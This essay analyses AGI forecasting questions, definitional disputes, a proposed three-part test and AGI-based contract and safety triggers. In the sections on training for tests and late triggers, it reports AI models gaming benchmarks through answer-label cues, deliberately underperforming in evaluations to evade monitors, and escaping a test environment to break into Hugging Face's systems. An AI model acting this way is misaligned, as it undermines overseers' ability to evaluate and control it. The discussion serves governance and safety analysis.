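The best-known AGI questions are on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the weaker one, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when somebody will announce a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in Hugh Loebner's contest
- get at least 90 per cent on Winograd sentences, where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The jug didn't fit under the shelf because it was too tall"
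- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

Matthew Barnett wrote the stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows pictures and sound, and is adversarial: the judges do their best to identify the machine. The system must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions. It must score at least 75 per cent in every subject and 90 per cent on average on a large exam compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

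The stronger question comes fairly close to two of the test's three parts, since building the model requires 3D reasoning and the long conversation requires some social skill. Neither question mentions driving.

### How the dates moved

The table gives the median forecast for each question at different times. The 2020 figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the rest from Metaculus.

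| When people made the forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 50 years away |
| Winter of 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Summer of 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between December 2024 and October 2025, the median for the weaker question moved ten months later, so the forecast for weak AGI stayed two years away. The median for the stronger question moved more than three years later in less than ten months, although AI was improving quickly. Forecasters may have started to read the criteria more closely, or the roughly 300 people who joined the stronger question in those months may have been more sceptical, but we can't tell which from the medians alone.

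The median date for the stronger question was still September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, but within months it moved almost two years earlier. The forecasters are still far from sure, and their combined forecast gives only a 50 per cent chance that the date will fall between March 2028 and October 2036.

### Which clauses keep the questions open

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. For the weaker one, current models are almost certainly able to pass the Winograd and SAT tests. But developers rarely reveal their training data, and old exams are easy to find online, so a model could answer every SAT question correctly without anyone being able to show that it had trained on fewer than ten exams. Montezuma's Revenge is probably achievable too, now that GPT-6 Astra has mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but the same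 system must also pass everything else.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it. In the 2018 final, each of four judges questioned every program for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half of them to win silver. GPT-4.5 fooled most of its judges in Jones and Bergen's study, but those judges were students and online workers who had five minutes. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 25 per cent chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. The post described that as hard to imagine, and no system met them all by then.

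A machine can also fail this clause without lacking any ability. Many commercial models refuse dangerous requests with a recognisable lecture, so a judge can identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. A company could train a model to refuse more like a person, but it may have no reason to.

The stronger question has the same difficulty in a longer form, and it also requires a robot. Current models would probably pass the exam and the programming clause, so the question remains open because of the model car and the two-hour conversation. Robots have assembled the frame of a chair, but only after engineers programmed the order of the steps. 80,000 Hours calls the robotics requirement too strict, because an AI might do remote jobs or scientific research long before it could build the model car. It also calls the question too loose, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific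 ideas. Both criticisms are fair if the forecast is about remote work. If the forecast also covers replacing people in physical jobs, the question should include a robot, but building one model car is a very small sample of physical work.

### What disputes over wording have taught

A forecasting question that depends on an outside contest or benchmark needs a rule for what happens if that contest or benchmark disappears. The Loebner contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then closed. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous", and the forecasters did not learn who had been right. The weaker AGI question remained usable because it requires a test *of the type* that would win silver, but somebody now has to decide which tests qualify.

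Relying on judges also causes problems. On Manifold, another forecasting site, the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve by the agreement of "industry experts". One trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Another bet against weak AGI only because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system, so their forecast was about the detailed criteria. *Forecasting AGI* discusses a different Manifold question, which requires an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. This is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it leaves the judge to decide nearly everything.

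The Forecasting Research Institute uses a vote. In April and May 2026, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). A vote always produces an answer, but it is easy to confuse what will happen with what people will say about it. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after critics found this confusion in it. The panel had estimated what percentage of its members would later choose each of three scenarios, not how likely each scenario was.

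### Barnett's replacement question

Barnett came to regard the stronger question as out of date and wrote another, Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It drops the robot, the exam and the programming problems. The conversation must last at least two hours. All the judges and human participants must have an expert understanding of AI and the ways it fails, and they all try to make the machine lose. The question resolves on the date a credible document reports a pass, and Metaculus's administrators exclude tests with cheating or conflicts of interest.

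The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human participants. With five human participants, each of those judges only has to rate it as more human than one of them. The machine passes even if all the other judges identify it correctly.

Barnett's rule fixes a fault in the silver-medal rule, though it sounds too generous. Suppose a machine imitates people perfectly, so the judges can only guess. When each of four judges compares it with one person, it fools each judge half the time, and its chance of fooling at least two is 11/16, or 69 per cent. It would therefore fail almost a third of the time through bad luck. Under Barnett's rule, each judge has a 5/6 chance of ranking it above at least one of five people, and with four judges it passes 98 per cent of the time.

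In October 2025, the median forecast for Barnett's replacement question was May 2029, between the medians for the two older questions. Barnett lost little by dropping the knowledge and programming requirements, because a long conversation with experts can cover both as well as an exam can. Dropping the robot requirement changed the question more, because a machine can pass without moving any physical objects.

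### The chance of passing all three parts

Suppose each part of the three-part test has a 50 per cent chance of being passed by a machine before a given year. The chance that all three will have been passed by then is 12.5 per cent (0.5³) if the results are independent, but 50 per cent if the parts are always passed together. Giving only the three separate chances therefore leaves the overall chance uncertain by a factor of four, or more if progress on one ability tends to come at the expense of another.

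The three abilities are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a general breakthrough that delivers all three by a given year, and that without it each has an independent 37.5 per cent chance of arriving. Each ability then has a 50 per cent chance (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375), and the chance of all three is about 24 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³). 3D reasoning and social interaction are probably more correlated with each other than with driving, because the same general models are improving at both, while robotaxis rely on special sensors, maps and software.

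The part of the test likely to be passed last has the most influence on the forecast. Suppose the chances of passing by a given date are 90 per cent for 3D reasoning, 80 per cent for social interaction and 20 per cent for driving. The chance of passing all three is 14 per cent if they are independent, and can't exceed 20 per cent even if they aren't. Under independence, doubling the chance for driving would raise the joint chance to 29 per cent, while making the other two certain would raise it only to 20 per cent.

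The same applies to dates, because a system passes the whole test only when it passes the last part. If the median dates for the three parts are 2028, 2029 and 2036, their average is 2031, but the median for the whole test can't be earlier than 2036 and can easily be later. Suppose each ability has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance of having a given ability then exceeds 50 per cent in the seventh year. If the abilities arrive independently, the chance of having all three doesn't reach 50 per cent until the fifteenth.

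Requiring a single system to pass every part of the test pushes the forecast date back further. One company may have the best self-driving system and another the best conversational system for years before anyone combines both abilities in one system.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Forecasts of "AGI" differ by decades, partly because they are forecasts of different things. The clearest evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. 80,000 Hours finds this puzzling, since occupations are made up of tasks, and suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought very carefully. Whatever the reason, the wording moved the median date by 69 years, even though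 the people and the evidence were the same.

A forecast of advanced AI may or may not require the AI to be able to drive. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, sharply shortened its forecasts, none of which require driving. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

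Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended several trends. A simple projection based on programmers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, while the group's main model gave February 2027 after they kept only the runs that matched the new estimate.

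The group's updates are directly comparable only when they forecast the same milestone. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", which replaces a company's programmers but not its researchers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The group's forecast moved by more than the roughly one year between mid-2028 and 2027, because the 2027 date is for a harder milestone.

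The table compares the main forecasts.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Physical work | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | Yes | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Yes | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A machine beats the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | No | 2050 |
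| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | The stronger question resolves | One model car | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | No | 2027 |

Definitions do not fully explain the gap between these forecasts. LEAP's forecasters and the AI Futures Project expect very different rates of progress. The LEAP definition, which Lee reports, leaves out physical work, yet its median is 20 years later than that of the Metaculus question that includes a robot. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI. If the two groups differed only in their definitions, the harder milestone would have the later date. The panel's vote might lag behind the technology, and LEAP asked its question months before METR's estimate, but neither accounts for a gap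 of more than 20 years.

Groups that used the same definition have also disagreed. 80,000 Hours notes that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by about 2048 when asked in 2022. In 2023 another group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, gave it 28 per cent by 2030. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, so some of the gap may reflect new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also differs slightly from the AI Futures Project over exactly the same milestone, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent.

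The groups that forecast later dates have been less accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the later forecasts less weight, though accuracy about 18 months of software progress is only modest evidence about when a single machine will be able to drive through snow and work well with colleagues.

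Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates could still expect the three-part test to take longer. Superhuman researchers might quickly design a better driver, but testing it in bad weather would take a winter. In the social part, the teams would need weeks with their new colleague and another month before giving their final opinion.

### A question about all three abilities

The following question could go on a forecasting site: "Will one AI system pass the 3D reasoning, driving and social parts of this test by 31 December 2030?" That date is close to the median for the stronger Metaculus question, so the answer is not obvious. Asking the same question for 2028 and 2035 would show how much the forecast probability rises with a later deadline.

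- *The developer enters one version of one system, with one harness, for every part, and lists its components beforehand. A general model must be in charge throughout.* The word "unified" has already caused disputes, so the question has to spell it out. This wording allows a general model to use a driving program but excludes a bundle of separate products.

- *On unseen tasks with pictures and video, and when directing a human helper in unfamiliar homes, the system does at least as well as the median of 200 adults.* The helper prevents a poor robot hand from holding the question open, as the model car may be doing on Metaculus. Keeping the tasks secret is also more practical than limiting what the system may have trained on, which outsiders can't check.

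- *On city streets, on freeways and in bad weather, the top of the 95 per cent interval for the system's crash rate is below the human rate that the tester published beforehand for similar roads. Of 200 trips drawn at random from those of the country's licensed drivers, it completes at least as many as the median driver would, and any trip with remote assistance counts as incomplete.* A count would be easier to check. LEAP, for example, asks when self-driving cars will make up 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), and Paul Christiano's robotaxi bets counted cities. But such counts also depend on prices, regulation and where companies choose to operate.

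- *Over eight weeks in 96 teams, the system does at least as well as the median human colleague in 96 similar teams at understanding individuals, following relationships and working with the team.* The system doesn't have to pass for a person, so it loses nothing by knowing the population of Norway or by declining a dangerous request in its usual manner.

- *All testing ends by 31 December 2030, and a tester with no financial stake in the result publishes every score by 30 June 2031. A part that is still undecided counts as a fail.* The extra six months keep a slow report from changing the answer. Counting undecided parts as fails may be harsh on a good system, but forecasters need the question to close.

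- *If nobody runs the whole test, the answer is no.* Otherwise the question could stay open forever. The drawback is that a low forecast may only mean that nobody is expected to pay for the test, so the site should also ask whether anyone will run it. If that has a 60 per cent chance, and a system would have a 30 per cent chance of passing, the forecast for the main question should be 18 per cent.

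- *If a task becomes unavailable, the judges may replace it with one that people find equally difficult, but they may not change a pass mark.* The end of the Loebner contest is reason enough for this clause.

- *Five judges, whom the site names when the question opens and who have no financial ties to an AI developer, settle disputes by majority vote and publish their reasons. They may rule only on whether the system met the clauses.* *Long list of AI questions* proposes a similar "resolution council" for questions that are hard to settle. Naming the judges early lets forecasters who distrust them stay out. The limit on what they may decide matters just as much, because a judge who thinks that a machine without a creative spark can't be an AGI should still have to answer yes if it passed.

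## Using the test to trigger decisions

A forecaster who is wrong about the three-part test loses points on a website. If a contract, law or safety rule depended on the result, one disputed driving trip could be worth billions of dollars or decide whether a company may release a model. People would have strong reasons to influence the result, and even a correct result could come too late to be useful.

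### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have already tried using AGI as a trigger. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". By 2023 OpenAI's policy was that its non-profit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, according to Fanatical Futurist (2023). The only public definition of AGI was the phrase in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work.

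The companies had privately agreed on a more precise definition in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report that, under this agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profits, but the companies could still have argued about what a system was *able* to earn. The figure also has little to do with generality. A narrow system might qualify by designing one very profitable drug, while a machine that could do everything a person can might not qualify if competition kept its price low.

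In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with fixed dates.

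| What was at stake | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Sales of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |
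| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

The payments were about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, so for every $10 billion of sales, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion. Microsoft would have lost the same amount, so neither company was a suitable judge. Without a public definition, a panel would have had to choose one while billions of dollars were at stake. The announcements give no reason for dropping the trigger, as Aguilera Briones points out, so they don't prove that it was unworkable. But a fixed date such as 2030 avoids any dispute over whether it has arrived. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, but this had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

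Other industries have learned to avoid vague triggers. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Newer bonds often depend on something easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. The three-part test is closer to a wind gauge than the charter's phrase is. But a storm can destroy a city while a gauge a few miles away records only a strong breeze. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and a precise test of AGI has the same weakness if the harm comes from an ability it doesn't measure.

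### Developers who train for the test

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

AI benchmarks provide many examples. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent without learning the wrong answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different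 one. In a biology test, some versions of the model inferred from a software label containing "single_true" that each question had exactly one right answer.

The best remedy is to use new tasks. OpenAI made another version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra's ability was real, even if its perfect score overstated it. Training for a test is also harmless if it requires learning the skill being tested. For example, a company can't easily prepare for 200 trips chosen from across a whole country without building a car that can drive there.

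Developers may instead want to fail if a pass brings restrictions. They could enter a weak version of the system or not enter at all. The model might also fail on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. A forecasting question can resolve as "no" if nobody runs the test, but a law with the same rule would reward companies for avoiding the test. The law would have to give the tester access to models the company hasn't released, and to enough of their training to look for deliberate failure.

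### Who chooses the tasks

A company that writes its own test has less need to cheat, because it can choose a threshold that suits it. To check whether Astra was dangerously good at biology, OpenAI had it predict how mutations change a protein's function. The threshold was an R² of 0.60, meaning its predictions would explain 60 per cent of the variation in the results. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI chose the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting it was difficult. Nothing suggests bad faith, and OpenAI did rate Astra "critical" for hacking, which delayed the release. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have chosen 0.60 if Astra had scored 0.65.

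A financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong, and developers often know best what their systems can do. It matters more that somebody fixes the rule before seeing the scores and that somebody else certifies the result. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for checking this, called DAF-AGI, which judges definitions of AGI rather than machines. It asks five questions:

- *Testability:* can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
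- *Generality:* does it require a wide range of abilities, which nobody can narrow after seeing the scores?
- *Autonomy:* does it state whether the system has to set its own goals?
- *Comparison:* does it specify which people or what standard the system must match?
- *Stability:* does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

Aguilera Briones applied these to one example from each of five families of definitions.

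| Family | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "Better than people at many tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human psychology | The ten-domain AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
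| Efficiency of learning | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, scored low on testability and was not rated on anything else. A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, who can check it or hear an appeal, and who may change the rule.

The results are plausible, but Aguilera Briones chose the examples and gave all the marks, and says that other people need to try the procedure before anyone can call it validated. The performance example is a reconstruction of a popular idea, not a published definition, so its low marks partly reflect its vague wording. The most useful idea is the audit, because a technically excellent definition can still leave the verdict to the company that profits from it, as OpenAI's clause did at first.

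The three-part test would do well on testability and comparison, since it has numerical pass marks and a human baseline. It would probably get only "partial" for generality, because it covers just three abilities. It would probably also get "partial" for autonomy, because it bans hidden human help but doesn't specify whether the machine must choose its own goals.

### Changing the standard after a success

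The AI effect is the tendency to decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. If a pass triggers a payment, whoever has to pay has a financial reason to argue that the test never required intelligence.

But a pass can also reveal that a test was bad, as it did with chess, so the rules need to let people revise the test without letting anyone undo a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, replaced its first benchmark with a harder one. Aguilera Briones praises the foundation for numbering the versions and explaining the change publicly, but gives ARC-AGI only a "partial" for stability because scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

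A contract or law that uses the three-part test should specify the version, and any revision should apply only to systems that enter later. Somebody may then have to pay out on a test that everyone now considers poor, as insurers sometimes do.

### A gradual change and a single pass mark

Suppose the median driver completes 190 of the 200 trips. A system that completes 189 fails and one that completes 190 passes, although their passengers couldn't tell them apart. The law has many cutoffs like this, such as speed limits and the voting age. We tolerate them because they are easy to apply and being just on the wrong side usually does little harm. But here, a difference of one trip could cost a company a fifth of its revenue.

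It would be better to divide the consequences into steps. A contract could cut the payments by a third for each part of the test that a system passes, so that a dispute over one trip would affect only a third as much money. Safety rules can work the same way. OpenAI already separates "high" from "critical" capabilities, and in November 2026 its leaders proposed that AI labs agree on a series of limits, with new safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). People will still argue about borderline cases, but the outcome of each argument will have smaller consequences.

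### When the test would come too late

The three-part test has a more serious fault as a safety trigger, which is that it can go off too late. A system can't pass until it reaches human level in all three of 3D reasoning, driving and social interaction, but danger starts when the first dangerous ability arrives, and that ability need not be one of the three. Suppose machines become expert hackers in 2026, automate AI research in 2027 and learn to drive through snow in 2032. The test couldn't trigger before 2032, six years after the danger began.

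The first of those dates is not hypothetical. Fried recalls that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but it proved a much better hacker than Sol. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI gave both models 22 pieces of software to attack, nearly all through flaws that the public didn't know about. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. Yet Astra scored below people on most tests of 3D reasoning, and nobody had published a driving result for it, so a safety rule that applied only once a model passed the three-part test would not have taken effect.

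The test is also slow. Its social part alone takes about three months, whereas OpenAI's decision about hacking took days. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent results had led it to conclude "last night" that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Nearly four weeks before releasing Astra, it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its stricter security rules.

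OpenAI acted because it *couldn't rule out* the danger, whereas a system passes the three-part test only if it *proves* its ability. For safety, OpenAI's burden of proof is the right one. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *c* the cost of restricting it needlessly and *h* the cost of failing to restrict it when it is dangerous. Restricting the model is better on average if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means that

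*p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*).

If *h* is 50 times *c*, the company should act as soon as *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Aguilera Briones similarly argues about definitions that a rule for controlling risk can accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a rule for announcing the arrival of AGI.

Delay matters more when AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly helping to build their successors. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice the historical pace. At that rate, a three-month test would span what used to be six months of progress, and the developer could easily have replaced the system before the tester announced a result.

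### When the test would come too early

A machine could also pass the test and be fairly harmless. It might drive like a careful adult, find its way around kitchens and get on with colleagues, but be poor at programming and biology. The safeguards that OpenAI uses for models capable of dangerous hacking would make this machine much less useful to people who can't drive, without protecting anyone.

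A machine could also pass the test too early for the result to guide economic policy. If the machine costs $80 an hour to run and the workers it could replace earn $25, few employers will buy it. A government that started compensating people for lost jobs as soon as a machine passed might do so years before anyone was replaced. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers to wait for the world economy to grow by 10 per cent a year, according to Reuters. No company could fake that growth, but it would come far too late to help the workers who had been replaced.

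A lucky pass matters more when the decision it triggers is permanent. Officials can lift a temporary restriction if the system fails the next test, but a partner that has permanently lost a licence can't easily get it back. Permanent consequences should therefore require the system to pass again on new tasks.

### Capability, compute and revenue

Several kinds of triggers that don't mention AGI already exist. The most direct are in AI companies' safety frameworks. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerably risky without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Under OpenAI's threshold for hacking, for example, a model is critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new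 kinds of attack given only a high-level goal.

People can accept such if-then commitments without agreeing on how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects no dangerous AI hackers before 2040 can accept the same rule as someone who expects them next month. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments. However, Open Philanthropy warns that such rules depend on accurate evaluations. The rules also don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list, and the company usually decides for itself whether a rule's condition has been met.

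Laws have mostly used triggers that are easier to measure than general intelligence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, and serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

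A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, so a compute threshold can trigger decisions before a dangerous model exists. But algorithms keep improving, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that relying on the compute threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

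Lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about two years of progress if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure is very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computers. A commenter points out that Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models may have used more computing. The threshold evidently misses some important models but may still catch the most powerful ones.

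Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss even if the amount of compute stays the same, so this measure would detect some progress that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. In that stage, a company could make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

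Revenue is even easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies from rules they can't afford to follow. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do, so a government or a start-up with no customers could train a dangerous model without triggering the rules. Anthropic's proposed measure of how much AI research is done by AI comes closest to solving the timing problem. It depends on the companies' internal records, although Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

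| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the three-part test | A machine with three ordinary human abilities | Dangerous abilities that arrive earlier |
| A particular dangerous ability | That danger, whatever the size of the model | Unlisted dangers and abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
| Training compute | Very large models, before training starts | Efficient models |
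| Revenue | Large companies that can afford to comply | Start-ups and governments |
| AI's share of AI research | Progress that is speeding up | Harm from models that do no research |

### Whether to drop the term AGI

If the other triggers work better for safety, one could argue that nobody needs the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Engineers can secure a model that hacks, and regulators can inspect it, without agreeing on whether it is generally intelligent. Dropping the term would also avoid a lot of argument, since Aguilera Briones is probably right that more evidence about what machines can do won't settle which abilities should count.

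However, companies can still make vague claims if they drop the term AGI. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" at that point. This goal has the same fault as the original clause. Secret definitions are no better. According to GeekWire, $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI depends partly on a milestone that is blacked out in the public filing. Some journalists have speculated that the milestone is AGI, but outsiders can't check.

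Lists of dangerous capabilities also leave out much of what people want to know. A machine that could do most ordinary jobs would matter a great deal to workers, even if it couldn't hack anything. A public test with fixed pass marks would let other people check a company's claim to have built artificial general intelligence, which is a good reason to keep one even if it is imperfect.

The three-part test could still trigger a modest decision. A pass could require a government to review its laws on employment, driving and liability within six months. If the pass came too early, the review would waste some officials' time. Safeguards against hacking and weapons would depend on separate tests of those abilities, so they would already be in place if the pass came too late.
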